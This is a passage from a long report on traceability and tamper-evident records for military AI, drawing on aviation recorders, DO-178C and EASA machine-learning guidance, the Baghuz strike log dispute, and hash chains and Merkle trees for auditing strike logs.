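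The recorders thus missed the last 4 minutes and 7 seconds, including almost everything the pilots did after the bird strike. South Korea sent them to the United States, where the NTSB confirmed the gap, according to ABC News' *Black boxes from South Korea plane crash failed to record*. An early theory was that the aircraft had lost all electrical power. AVweb's *Last Four Minutes Of CVR, FDR Data Missing From Jeju Crash* reports that the aircraft stopped broadcasting its position when the recorders stopped.

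The US parameter list includes engine thrust, hydraulic pressure, landing gear position and the state of the electrical system. Investigators could probably have used those four readings to answer many of the technical questions about Muan, but a recorder cannot store them without power. The latest voice recorders contain a battery in case power is lost. If the theory is right, the Jeju Air aircraft, which dated from 2009, had no working backup.

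Investigators had good evidence of a bird strike from other sources. They found feathers and blood from Baikal teal, a kind of duck, in both engines, and a security camera had filmed the aircraft close to a flock. But this evidence does little to explain why the pilots chose to land as they did. When an interim report pointed to pilot error, bereaved families said they distrusted the board and demanded the original data, including the contents of the recorders, according to Asia Business Daily's *Jeju Air Disaster Bereaved Families*.

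The families had reason to be suspicious, because the board belonged to the transport ministry and the inquiry had to consider the ministry's own responsibility for the disaster. Asia News Network's *South Korean President Lee vows all-out investigation* reports that the families objected in particular to the concrete structure near the runway, and that an independent investigating body was one of their central demands. Asia Business Daily's *Police Investigate Jeju Air Disaster, Execute Search and Seizure* explains that police needed a search warrant to get the board's internal documents, because the law allows the board to hand them over only voluntarily. The police did not treat any of the board's staff as suspects.

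South Korea then moved the board out of the ministry. By July 2026 the board reported to the prime minister and had a new chair, who promised to speed up the Jeju Air investigation (정, 2026, *항공·철도사고조사위원회 위원장에 최기영 인하대 교수*). ICAO's 12-month target for a final report had passed seven months earlier.

The criminal case has moved slowly too. In August 2026, police asked prosecutors to indict seven transport ministry officials over an allegedly false press release (95.5 WSB, *South Korean police seek indictments of 7 transport ministry officials*, 2026). Police had still referred nobody to prosecutors over the cause of the crash 604 days after it, according to *600일 기다렸는데… 무안참사 첫 송치는 허위 보도자료 작성 국토부 공무원* (안, 2026).

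### What armed forces could copy

Armed forces could adopt most of the technical rules on their own. They could set a list of what each system must record, put every log on a common clock and keep the documents needed to interpret the values. Enforcement would be harder. The aviation list is binding because an airline may not fly without a recorder, so a military equivalent would need someone with the power to switch off targeting software whose log is not running. The comparison with flight recorders is also less apt because a targeting pipeline is spread across several networks and offices, while an aircraft is a single machine. Designers of logs for language models have made the same comparison.

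Retention is more urgent for armed forces than for airlines. After a missile hits the wrong house, the software at headquarters goes on processing new targets, much as the Alaska Airlines recorder went on taping while the aircraft was parked at the gate. Word of civilian deaths may arrive weeks later, from a relative or a journalist. A force that keeps its logs for 30 days, as Boeing kept its video, could lose the evidence before anyone asks for it. Automatically preserving the whole file after every strike would be safer than waiting for a complaint. Text logs take up little space, but storing all the drone video would cost much more, so a force would have to decide which footage to keep.

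The independence of investigators is harder to copy. Fogarty's inquiry into Vincennes lacked it, and so did South Korea's board while it belonged to the transport ministry. The Korean reform suggests a government can fix this by moving the investigators out of the ministry, although it took a disaster and more than a year of pressure from families. A military investigation board might report to parliament or the head of government and employ people with security clearance. It would also need the legal power to take logs from a commander or software supplier without their permission.

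Foreign participation would be even harder to arrange after an air strike, because the foreign state with the strongest interest may be the enemy. At Muan, American and French investigators assisted, which made it more difficult for South Korea to hide a finding.

The rule against assigning blame transfers least well to military strikes. Pilots almost never intend to crash, whereas a strike is a deliberate use of force. An investigation whose evidence could never reach a prosecutor would conflict with the duty to investigate war crimes. But without any protection, analysts would have good reason not to report near misses, such as a wrong target nomination that a colleague caught in time.

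One compromise would be to protect what people tell safety investigators and leave the machine logs open to prosecutors. In the invented case of the truck, Colonel B could then explain in confidence why he approved the strike after 25 seconds, and a prosecutor could still see from the log how long he took. Recorded conversation in the headquarters would be harder to classify, because it is both a log and a kind of testimony. Aviation rules protect such recordings, but a war crimes prosecutor would probably want them more than any other record.

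## Traceability in aviation software under DO-178C

Civil aviation developers have for decades kept documents that link each software requirement to its code and tests in both directions, now under the standard DO-178C. This is called design traceability. A flight recorder can show that a stall warning did not sound, but investigators need these documents to find out why. The method depends on people writing the software's rules, so it works badly for machine learning, and regulators are still developing a substitute.

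The American standards body RTCA publishes DO-178C jointly with its European counterpart EUROCAE, which calls it ED-12C. The previous edition introduced tracing in both directions, according to Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?*. The FAA's *Airborne Software Assurance* (2013) presents the standard as one acceptable way, but not the only one, to show that software meets the safety regulations. Under the FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017), a company that chooses the standard should satisfy every objective for its software's level. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) keeps its guidance closely aligned with the FAA's, according to its *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

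### Five software levels

Engineers first consider how the failure of a function would affect the aircraft and the people on board. The severity of that failure sets a level from A to E. Engineers then allocate levels to the subsystems that perform the function, as LDRA's *DO-178C Technical Briefing* describes. The numbers of objectives below come from Rapita Systems, which sells software-testing tools.

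| Level | Severity of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a large loss of safety margin | 69 |
| C | Major: injuries, or a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 |
| D | Minor: slightly more work or some discomfort | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 |

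An objective is something the developer must demonstrate with evidence, for example that the source code matches its requirements. For some objectives, someone other than the author must check the work, and this requirement applies most often at level A.

Among levels A to D, tracing and testing obligations increase most between D and C. At level D, developers must test the software against its high-level requirements but need not trace individual pieces of code. At level C, they must trace the code, and their tests must together run every statement in the program. Level B also requires the tests to make every decision in the code evaluate to both true and false. At level A, testers must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

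Regulators want catastrophic failures to happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. A single test of that length would take about 114,000 years, so testing alone cannot prove that software meets the target. DO-178C calls instead for evidence of how carefully people built and checked the software.

### A stall warning, from requirement to test

A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. Suppose a manufacturer wants software to warn the pilots before this happens, and its safety engineers assign the function to level B. Modern Requirements' *DO-178C Compliance Guide* lists the traceability links the manufacturer needs, and the table illustrates them with invented details.

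| Link | Stall-warning example |
|---|---|
| System requirement S-7 | The aircraft shall warn the pilots before the wing stalls, with flaps up or down |
| High-level requirement H-31 | With flaps up, the software shall turn on the warning when the wing's angle reaches 14 degrees |
| Low-level requirement L-31 | Average the last four sensor readings; if the result is 14.0 or more, set the warning flag to 1 |
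| Source code | File "stall", lines 212 to 218 |
| Test case T-88 | Supply averages of 13.9, 14.0 and 14.1; expect off, on, on |
| Test result | Build 3.2, 5 March: off, on, on; pass |

The high-level requirement states what the software must do, and the low-level requirement gives enough detail for a programmer to write the code without asking further questions.

A reviewer who starts at S-7 and works down will also reach H-32, which covers flight with the flaps down. Lowered flaps make this wing stall at a smaller angle, so H-32 sets the threshold at 11 degrees. H-32 has a low-level requirement and code, but no test. The programmer had copied the flaps-up code and forgotten to change the threshold from 14 degrees to 11. The software passes all its existing tests, yet on a landing approach it would warn the pilots three degrees late. The reviewer sees the gap in the table and asks for a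 test, which the code fails.

Tracing from the code back to the requirements exposes a different fault. Line 230, which switches the warning off when the airspeed is below 60 knots, has no link to any requirement. A programmer added it to prevent false alarms while the aircraft taxied. But a blocked airspeed sensor can read zero in flight, and line 230 would then silence a genuine warning. Tests based on the requirements would probably miss this because no requirement mentions airspeed. A coverage tool, which records the code that each test runs, would report that line 230 had never run.

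The team must then delete the line or write a requirement to justify it. Engineers call this a derived requirement because it comes from a design choice rather than a higher-level requirement. The team must send it to the safety engineers, who have a good chance of spotting the problem with the sensor.

A missing link between code and its requirement is easier to find than Boeing's missing removal record, because the code exists and a tool can list every line that isn't linked to a requirement.

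Traceability cannot show that 14 degrees is the right threshold for the wing. If the aerodynamics team supplied too high an angle, every trace link would still be valid, but the warning would come too late. Only other evidence, such as flight tests, can reveal that error.

### Why machine learning breaks the chain

Now suppose that the manufacturer replaces the threshold with a neural network trained on recordings of flights. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds them up and passes the total through a simple function:

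y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x values are inputs such as wing angle and airspeed, the w values are weights, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the weights and b until the network's outputs match the recorded examples. An engineer can still trace the code, which consists of a few loops that multiply and add, but the same code would run if the network had learned a task other than recognising stalls. The behaviour depends on thousands of weights acting together, and each weight that affects the response at 14 degrees also affects it at other angles.

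Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people cannot interpret a neural network's individual weights and therefore cannot link them to requirements as they would lines of code. Coverage tools also lose their value, because every input exercises all the units to some degree and a single test can produce 100 per cent coverage. In conventional software, these tools can expose unwanted code by finding lines that no test runs, but an unwanted behaviour in a neural network has no separate line for them to find.

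Engineers can still trace a requirement to a test and see whether the network gives a warning at 11 degrees with the flaps down, but they cannot start with part of the network and establish why it is there. They can therefore check for behaviour they thought of, but they lose their best method of finding behaviour they did not. In the invented case of the drone and the truck, detector 4.2 could have passed every test on launchers and ordinary lorries without its developers learning that it mistook steel pipes for launchers.

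According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers a system unsuitable for safety applications if nobody can understand or track it. Regulators have been more willing to look for other evidence.

### Proposed repairs

The most detailed proposal is EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), which covers systems that assist a person or work alongside one. It centers on "learning assurance", meaning evidence about the data and the training process as well as the code. Aviation Today's *EASA Awaits Industry Feedback* (2021) reported that when EASA proposed learning assurance that year, it identified the main difficulty as guaranteeing that a model trained on samples would perform adequately on new data.

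Developers first write requirements for the data's origin, accuracy and labelling, and for the range of conditions it must represent. They must be able to trace the data from its source through each processing step. They divide it into separate sets for training, validation during training, and testing, and keep all three sets and the processing tools under version control.

For the stall network, a data requirement might call for 500 recorded stalls with the flaps down and ice on the wing. If nobody has collected them, the trace table will show a gap, as it did for the missing test. But the recordings only make it more likely that the network will learn the right response, whereas line 212 directly implements the 14-degree rule. Judging whether a data set is complete is also difficult, and EASA cites research which found that it takes several methods and a lot of expert judgement in each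 case.

Developers also define an operating domain, a list of the conditions in which the system must work. For a camera system, it might give ranges for brightness, blur and weather. EASA wants tests to cover every pair of parameters in this domain, which partly replaces the lost measure of code coverage. Ten parameters divided into five ranges each give almost 9.8 million combinations, but only 1,125 pairs of ranges. Each test covers 45 pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen tests could cover them all. They might still miss a fault that appears only when three conditions coincide, such as ice, lowered flaps and a steep turn.

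According to mefby's blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a 2026 draft of the concept paper treats the operating domain as a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers may be unable to say which rule produced an output, but they can say whether the system was working in conditions its developers had planned for. This tells an investigator much less, because it does not explain errors that occur within the domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a German Aerospace Center paper, says that developers lack guidance on how to define these domains and proposes a standard table format.

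After training, developers freeze the model and check it against the test set. They then convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and check it again, because different hardware or arithmetic can change the results. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements down one side and tests up the other. The extra cycle of training and checking turns the diagram into a W.

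The last repair is to have the system report its confidence during operation and check that its inputs are within the operating domain and its outputs within set limits. If the stall network received an unfamiliar combination of readings, the aircraft could fall back on the simple 14-degree rule. Monitoring is less useful against a confident error in ordinary conditions. It might have missed the error with the truck, which was on a normal road and scored well above the alert threshold.

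### Records of the system in use

EASA also expects developers to provide a way to record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards. These recordings support operational traceability. EASA intends them to help airlines and other operators check that their staff use the system safely, developers look for drift from the conditions they had assumed, and official investigators reconstruct accidents.

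Recording should start automatically, no later than the system does, and continue as long as the system operates. For routine monitoring, the data should show the nature, time and severity of each departure from expected behaviour, with the sequence of inputs and outputs around it. The record should also include the run-time monitors' results. Users need the tools and documents to convert the record into a readable form.

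Accident investigators should also be able to tell when communication between the system and its user failed. EASA notes that this may require voice recordings or images of the user's workstation. Fogarty had neither for the captain of the USS Vincennes. An airborne system also needs a crash-resistant memory that can hold data for long periods without power.

The guidance covers only safety investigations under Annex 13 and its European equivalent. EASA includes auditability in its framework but treats some other accountability questions as outside its remit. An armed force that copied these objectives would have good evidence for its engineers, but it would need separate rules to give a court access to that evidence.

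### Status in late 2026

None of the new documents has the standing of DO-178C. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) still listed its latest concept paper and its rulemaking text as proposals.

| Document | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Machine learning that assists or works with people | Published in March 2024; guidance only |
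| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 3 | Adds other AI techniques and systems with little or no human involvement | Draft published on 3 June 2026; consultation ended on 12 August |
| EASA rulemaking proposal NPA 2025-07 | Detailed specifications for trustworthy AI | Proposed on 10 November 2025 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Development of machine learning for aircraft and air traffic systems | Publication planned for June 2026; unclear whether it took place |

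The rulemaking proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act and first covers the aviation domains that the Act names. EASA hopes to extend the framework to others. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal in 2026 would write the framework into the rules for each domain. EASA's September list did not include that second proposal.

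ED-324, which the American body SAE International calls ARP6983, is the intended industry standard for machine learning. SAE and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019. Their *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021) set out the problems with existing standards. The committee opened a draft for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). Its slides from that month, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication, with supporting documents due a year later.

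Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. EASA will not initially accept machine learning at those two levels. The FAA objects that the draft pays too much attention to the development process and too little to the finished model. It wants applicants to measure the deployed model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in input and several other properties.

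An investigator would want both kinds of evidence. The FAA's measurements would help show how often the model makes a certain error, and EASA's records might show that the error came from a gap in the training data.

The FAA has agreed to a method for approving one neural network, which Collins Aerospace built to suggest efficient cruising altitudes. Collins described the network's design, operating domain and training data, and supplied test results. The software is at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion. DO-178C does not require developers to trace code at that level, so the project avoided the hardest part of the problem.

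### Applying the method to a language model

A general-purpose language model adds a difficulty, because the organisation using it usually had no control over its training. EASA's 2024 paper does not yet cover such models, but its guidance on other ready-made models suggests what a buyer would have to do. The buyer compares the model's intended purpose and operating domain with its own, checks the available documents and tests the model on its own data. It can rely on the supplier's documents for many of the training objectives. If those documents are inadequate, the buyer must meet the objectives itself, which is impossible if the supplier will not disclose the training data.

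Two other parts of the guidance are hard to apply to language models. EASA expects buyers to deactivate functions they do not need, but the weights that let a language model write a poem also help it summarise an intelligence report. A buyer can restrict what users ask but cannot remove the unwanted abilities one by one. Under the guidance, test data should also be independent of the training data, but the buyer may be unable to find out whether the model saw the test material in training. Writing new tests and keeping them secret reduces this risk.

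An operating domain is hard to define for free text, though a buyer can narrow it. For example, the software could accept only reports in a fixed format and require the model to choose from a short list of answers. The programs that prepare the reports and check the answers are ordinary software, so developers can trace them completely from requirements to tests and back.

The link from a requirement to a test of the whole system also transfers to language models. Suppose an army requires that every machine-written summary keep any mention of civilians in the original reports. Testers could write 200 reports that mention civilians, have the model summarize them, count the omissions, and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model. This would give the army an error rate for each version, much as the FAA wants for aircraft. The rate would not explain why an omission happened, and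 it might not hold for reports unlike those tested.

Recording inputs, outputs and what the user saw is also possible without access to the training data. A language model that works as an agent, taking several steps and using other software, needs a longer record. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) includes the agent's tool use and changes to its memory. Memory changes matter because they can alter the agent's behavior even if its weights stay the same.

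Al-Refai and colleagues favour graded certification similar to aviation's. A targeting system would be hard to place on that scale. Its errors can kill people, which suggests level A or B, where EASA does not yet accept machine learning. A supplier might argue for level D on the grounds that a person makes the decision, as with the Collins software. That argument is reasonable for a pilot choosing a cruising altitude, since a poor suggestion mostly wastes fuel, but it is much weaker for a hurried approval like Colonel B's. The supplier would need records from actual use to show that commanders regularly catch the system's mistakes.

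## The Baghuz strike log and tamper-evident records

The tapes from the USS Vincennes were good evidence partly because their documented chain of custody left little chance to alter them. Other logs may stay for months with the unit whose conduct they describe. After an American air strike at Baghuz in Syria in March 2019, a military lawyer alleged that a unit had put false entries in its strike log, the running record of its attacks. The general who later reviewed the strike found no evidence of a cover-up, but the Pentagon published only a summary of his review.

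### The strike and the allegation

By 18 March 2019, American-backed Syrian forces had isolated the last territory of the Islamic State group, where fighters were living among thousands of relatives. Just Security's *Centcom's Full Statement on Baghuz Strike* (2021) reprints, with notes, US Central Command's later account of that day. According to the statement, as many as 200 fighters counter-attacked before dawn. After 10 a.m. a Syrian unit in danger of being overrun asked for air strikes and reported that the area was clear of civilians. The American strike team had one drone left overhead, with a standard-definition camera, and saw no civilians either. An F-15 then dropped three 500-pound bombs. Central Command had first said two of them were 2,000-pound bombs, and blamed its press office for the error.

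Staff at an air operations centre were watching high-definition video from another drone, which the strike team did not know was there. In *What we know about a 2019 U.S. airstrike in Syria*, an interview by Schifrin and Sagalyn, the New York Times reporter Dave Philipps said the staff saw a large group of what appeared to be mostly women and children sheltering on low ground when the bombs fell. Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak, an Air Force lawyer at the centre, ordered the aircrews to preserve their video and reported a possible war crime. According to Philipps, Korsak's superiors repeatedly told him to drop it. Korsak went to the Air Force's criminal investigators and then to the Defense Department's inspector general.

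The New York Times published its investigation in November 2021. *Warren Calls for Senate Armed Services Committee Investigation* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2021) quotes the main charges: officials knew the death toll almost immediately but played it down, delayed and classified reports, and did not tell top leaders, while coalition forces bulldozed the site. Every mention of the strike was removed from the inspector general's report. Philipps added that the unit that called in the strike had also investigated it.

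According to The Promethean (2021), a student newspaper that summarised the Times's reporting, Korsak accused a unit of deliberately falsifying its log and "clearly seeking to cover up the incidents". The plural "incidents" suggests that he meant more than one strike.

Other parts of the record were also in dispute. Central Command said the high-definition drone's operator reported possible civilians several hours after the strike, while the Times reported that officers raised the alarm within minutes. Eugene Tate, who worked on the case for the inspector general, obtained video from several drones but could not locate the footage from the one the strike team used.

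### What the Army review accepted and rejected

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked General Michael Garrett to review the case. According to Garrett's summary, *Review of the Civilian Casualty Incident* (U.S. Army Forces Command, 2022), his committee of 20 examined 124 documents, 25 reports and 29 hours of video. He accepted that the military had missed its own deadlines and never closed the inquiry, which kept the strike out of reports to Congress. He also accepted that the ground commander had relied on data that was "not fully accurate".

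Garrett rejected the more serious charges. He judged the commander's decision reasonable given the repeated confirmations he had received that no civilians were in the area, and found no violation of the law of war. He also found no evidence that anyone had caused the delays to conceal something. He agreed with an earlier decision to close an August 2019 complaint to the inspector general as unsubstantiated, and wrote that some of its assertions rested on inaccurate or false information. He does not list those assertions, and the summary does not mention the strike log. Korsak's allegation therefore remains unproven, and outsiders cannot tell whether Garrett tested it.

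The casualty figures are also difficult to check. In 2021 Central Command counted at least 16 fighters and 4 civilians among the dead and could not classify more than 60 other casualties. *Pentagon review says troops didn't violate law in Syria airstrike* (Baldor, 2022) gives Garrett's figures as 52 enemy dead, one of them a child, and 4 civilians. CIVIC, a group that works to protect civilians in war, cites officials who told the Times that the assessment had counted every adult man at the site as a fighter. CIVIC asked the Pentagon to publish the full review.

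Nobody was disciplined. According to Common Dreams (2022), Tate told the Times that he had seen senior officials try to bury reports of the bombing. Readers of the summary must decide whether to believe him or Garrett.

To settle such a dispute, an outsider would want to know whether anyone changed the log after the event and whether its entries were true when written. Cryptography can largely be used to check for later changes.

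### A chain of three entries

A hash function turns a record of any length into a hash, its short digital fingerprint. The same record always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change gives a different one. In a hash chain, the calculation for each entry also includes the hash of the entry before it:

h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3)

Since h₂ was calculated from h₁ in the same way, h₃ depends on all three entries.

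Real hash functions take too much work to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy one. It adds 31 times the previous hash to the entry's number, divides the sum by 997 and keeps the remainder. The entries come from the invented strike on the truck. Each entry's number is the time followed by two digits of detail, so an approval at 06:29 after 25 seconds becomes 62,925.

| Entry | As a number | Hash in the log | Correct hash if someone changes 25 seconds to 95 |
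|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 06:14, detector score 0.85 | 61,485 | 668 | 668 |
| 2. 06:29, summary open for 25 seconds | 62,925 | 882 | 952 |
| 3. 06:33, one missile released | 63,301 | 913 | 92 |

For entry 2, the sum is 31 × 668 + 62,925 = 83,633, which leaves a remainder of 882. Suppose Colonel B is embarrassed by the 25 seconds and changes them to 95. The entry's number becomes 62,995 and its hash should be 952, but the log still shows 882. If he also replaces 882 with 952, entry 3's hash should become 92, but the log still shows 913.

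The toy function has only 997 possible results, so a forger could search for a false entry with the same result as the true one. For example, an approval at 06:39 after 22 seconds also gives 882. SHA-256, a widely used function, has 32-byte results and about 10⁷⁷ possible values, which makes such a search infeasible with any known method. A force that keeps its records for decades would still have to hash them again with a newer function if the old one began to look weak.

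### Why someone else must hold the latest hash

Colonel B can defeat the chain if he controls the whole log. After changing entry 2, he can replace 882 with 952 and 913 with 92, and all the entries agree again. Deleting entry 3 is even easier, since the first two still form a valid chain.

Both tricks fail if somebody outside the colonel's control already has a note that the hash after entry 3 was 913. Engineers call this anchoring. The note protects every entry up to that point but none written later, so a force that lodges a hash once an hour leaves up to an hour of entries open to revision. An office that answers to the colonel's own commander would be a poor holder, and a parliamentary inspector or a court would be better. If several holders compared notes, the force could not give each of them a different version.

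In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach assume that the organisation running the log cannot be trusted. Auditors repeatedly challenge it to prove that particular entries are still present and that the current log is consistent with the one they saw before. In their slides, Crosby and Wallach note that this protects only events recorded before the log's operator turned dishonest, and that nobody knows when that happened. The lodged hashes also expose tampering only if auditors ask for proofs.

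### Signatures and outside timestamps

A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check. If Colonel B signs entry 2 with his key, a database administrator cannot rewrite the entry without that key. The colonel can still sign a new version himself, so a signature does not replace an anchor. A signature also identifies a key, not a person, so an aide who has borrowed the colonel's card and code can approve a strike in his name.

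An outside timestamping service receives an entry's hash, adds the time from its own clock and signs the two together, which proves that the entry existed by then. Such a timestamp on the first warning from the high-definition drone at Baghuz might have settled whether the warning was recorded within minutes or only after several hours.

A timestamp cannot rule out that an entry was written earlier. For instance, staff might write the legal justification for a strike before they have the evidence. To rule this out, an entry can include something that nobody could have known earlier, such as the latest hash from another organisation's log. *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement* (Maniatis and Baker, 2002) describes how to link the histories of services that distrust each other. Suppose an army copies the navy's latest hash into its log at 06:00, and the navy copies the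 army's at 07:00. The army must have written the entries in between during that hour, and it cannot insert another one later unless the navy changes its log too.

### Proving one entry among a million

To prove that an early entry belongs to a simple chain of a million entries, the army would have to hand over nearly all the later entries, or at least a hash of each. The hashes would come to about 32 megabytes, and the entries themselves would disclose other operations.

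A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs until a single top hash remains. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains that a change to any record alters the hashes above it, including the top one. The force therefore needs to lodge only the top hash.

If a log holds eight records and an inspector wants proof that record 3 is among them, the force supplies record 3 and three hashes: the hash of record 4, the hash covering records 1 and 2, and the hash covering records 5 to 8. The inspector hashes record 3, combines it with each supplied hash in turn, and compares the result with the top hash the force lodged earlier. If they match, record 3 was in the log when the force lodged that hash, and nobody has changed it since.

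The proof needs one hash for each level of pairing. Eight records need three levels because 2³ = 8. A million records need 20, because 2¹⁹ is 524,288 and 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes each, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text. Two million records need only one more hash.

The 20 hashes reveal almost nothing about the other strikes, provided each entry includes a long random number when it is hashed. Without that number, an outsider could guess a short, predictable entry by hashing every plausible approval time until one matched.

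Tamper-evident logging is unlikely to be too slow. Crosby and Wallach's tree handled more than 1,750 new events and more than 8,000 audits a second. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian have since proposed a tamper-evident log for language models in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026).

A proof of this kind shows that an entry is in the log, but not that no other entry contradicts it. Somebody has to read the whole log to establish that. For similar public logs, Google expects a small number of dedicated auditors to do such checks. Auditors of a military log would need security clearance and a legal right of access.

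### Units that lose their network link

A drone, ship or patrol may be out of contact for hours because of jamming, hills or deliberate radio silence. It can keep adding entries to its own chain, but it cannot deposit the latest hash. Anyone who controls the equipment could then rewrite everything since the last deposit.

The gap can be kept short because a hash is only 256 bits, which a slow radio link of 1,200 bits a second can send in about a fifth of a second. A unit could therefore deposit its hash during a contact far too short for sending video. It could also exchange hashes with a neighbouring unit over a short-range link.

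Sealed hardware that only allows new entries would also help, although Crosby and Wallach point out that such devices are secure only if they work correctly. Headquarters should also log when each unit's deposits stopped and resumed. An investigator can then treat entries from the gap as weaker evidence, and look further into any unit whose link tends to fail just before its strikes.

A lodged hash can prove that a particular file existed, but it cannot restore the file if, for example, a drone crashes with the only copy of a video. A hash of the footage that Tate was looking for would have stopped anyone from passing off another file as the original, but it would not have recovered the footage for him.

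### A treaty built on lodged hashes

In 2013 two physicists applied these ideas to arms control. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, wanted states to ban weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision, while still allowing remotely controlled ones. Inspectors could not enforce such a ban by examining a drone, because the same aircraft can work either way and its owner can change the software after they leave. Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking each attack afterwards:

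1. The operator's console records the images and data on the screen, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes for the operator and the responsible commander. The state keeps this record.
2. A "glass box", a device with a publicly known design, stores a hash of the record together with the time of the order to attack.
3. A similar box on the weapon notes when it fired. The console sends its hash to the weapon immediately afterwards, which shows that the two were in contact. The order must carry an earlier time than the shot.
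4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hashes during periodic visits. If they have good reason to suspect an illegal autonomous attack, they ask the state for the record and check that its hash matches.

The state thus commits itself to one version of events without having to reveal it during the war. Altmann's updated account, *Verification Is Possible* (2024), adds random checks to those that follow a challenge and suggests a delay of months, probably not much more than a year. Suspicion might arise if a weapon reacted faster than a person could, or if a swarm split into more groups than its operators could plausibly control. For a weapon that destroys itself in the attack, the control station would receive and store the data beforehand.

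A leak of the collected hashes would show how many attacks took place and when, because the times are stored with them, although Gubrud and Altmann say it would reveal only gibberish. They also want the state to be able to disclose selected details to an inquiry, but a single hash can confirm only the complete record. The state would need to divide the record into parts and put them in a Merkle tree so that it could disclose one part and keep the rest secret.

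Cheating is a harder problem, because a state might use a console it never registered or refuse to open the record when challenged. Inspectors would then have grounds for suspicion but no proof. Altmann accepts that cheating still needs systematic study. He considers the cost of the scheme negligible, since armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks, and regards a lack of political will as the main obstacle. By his 2024 count, more than 100 states had called for a binding agreement and ten opposed one. Without a treaty, a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes of records from states that volunteered.

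The scheme would not have covered the bombs at Baghuz, because a crewed F-15 dropped them. It is meant to show that a human gave the order, which nobody disputes in that case. A version for investigating civilian deaths would have to cover crewed aircraft and let someone demand the records on the grounds that civilians died.

### Entries that were false or missing from the start

Korsak alleged that people had entered false information, which is different from altering a true entry later. If he was right, a hash chain would have preserved the false entries. It might have made them more convincing, since an investigator could have confirmed that nobody had changed the log since the day of the strike.

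A false entry is easier to expose when another person or machine has recorded the same event. At Baghuz, the high-definition video could have been used to check the strike log. Just Security's *Questions on the Baghuz Strikes* asks whether the Pentagon has any procedure for ensuring that strike logs match the surveillance feeds. The original investigation recommended high-definition video for similar strikes and coordination with other drones in the area, and Central Command said it had adopted both. These changes were meant to prevent civilian deaths, but they should also give investigators better footage to compare with the log.

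The comparison takes staff, and the Pentagon now has fewer people for such work. In his memo *Timely and Thorough Assessments of Reported Civilian Harm Incidents* (Department of Defense, 2022), Austin criticised the original Baghuz inquiry for accepting gaps in its information and ordered commanders to document every review. He also ordered a plan that included a centre for civilian protection (Human Rights Watch, 2022). Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the centre went from 40 staff to nine during 2025 and scrapped its database of civilian harm records.

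Entries that nobody wrote are harder still to find. A chain can show that someone removed entry 14, but not that an event was never recorded, much as Boeing's inspectors could not notice the absence of a removal form that nobody had created. Physical counts can help. If an F-15 takes off with six bombs and lands with three, the log should account for three, and an armourer's stock list will expose an attack that the strike team left out. But a stock list cannot show that an analyst noticed children on the screen and did not write it down. An investigator can discover that omission only if the video survives and someone else watches it.

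## Defence rules on traceable AI

A missing entry in an audit record proves little unless a rule required that entry. The United States, Britain, Australia and NATO all have policies that call for military AI that people can understand, trace or oversee. Many of these policies are statements of principle. The main American rule on weapons is binding and requires that staff be able to audit a system, but it lets engineers decide what the system should store.

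### What "traceable" means in American policy

In February 2020 the US defence secretary adopted five ethical principles for AI, including that it should be "traceable". This principle requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, including through "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedures and documentation". It is mostly about tracing how a system was designed. In the invented case of the truck, a developer could satisfy it with good documentation of how engineers trained detector 4.2, even if the detector stored none of its results.

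The Department of Defense strengthened the principle in January 2023 with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the 2020 principles. The directive binds the department's own staff, but it is not a law, and the department can rewrite it.

The directive also requires developers to build in appropriate technology and data that are "auditable by" the relevant personnel, who must be able to understand and explain them. The department does not define "appropriate" or "relevant" here, or specify which data a weapon must store or how long anyone must keep them. The relevant personnel are presumably the department's own, so a weapon could meet this requirement without leaving anything a court could examine.

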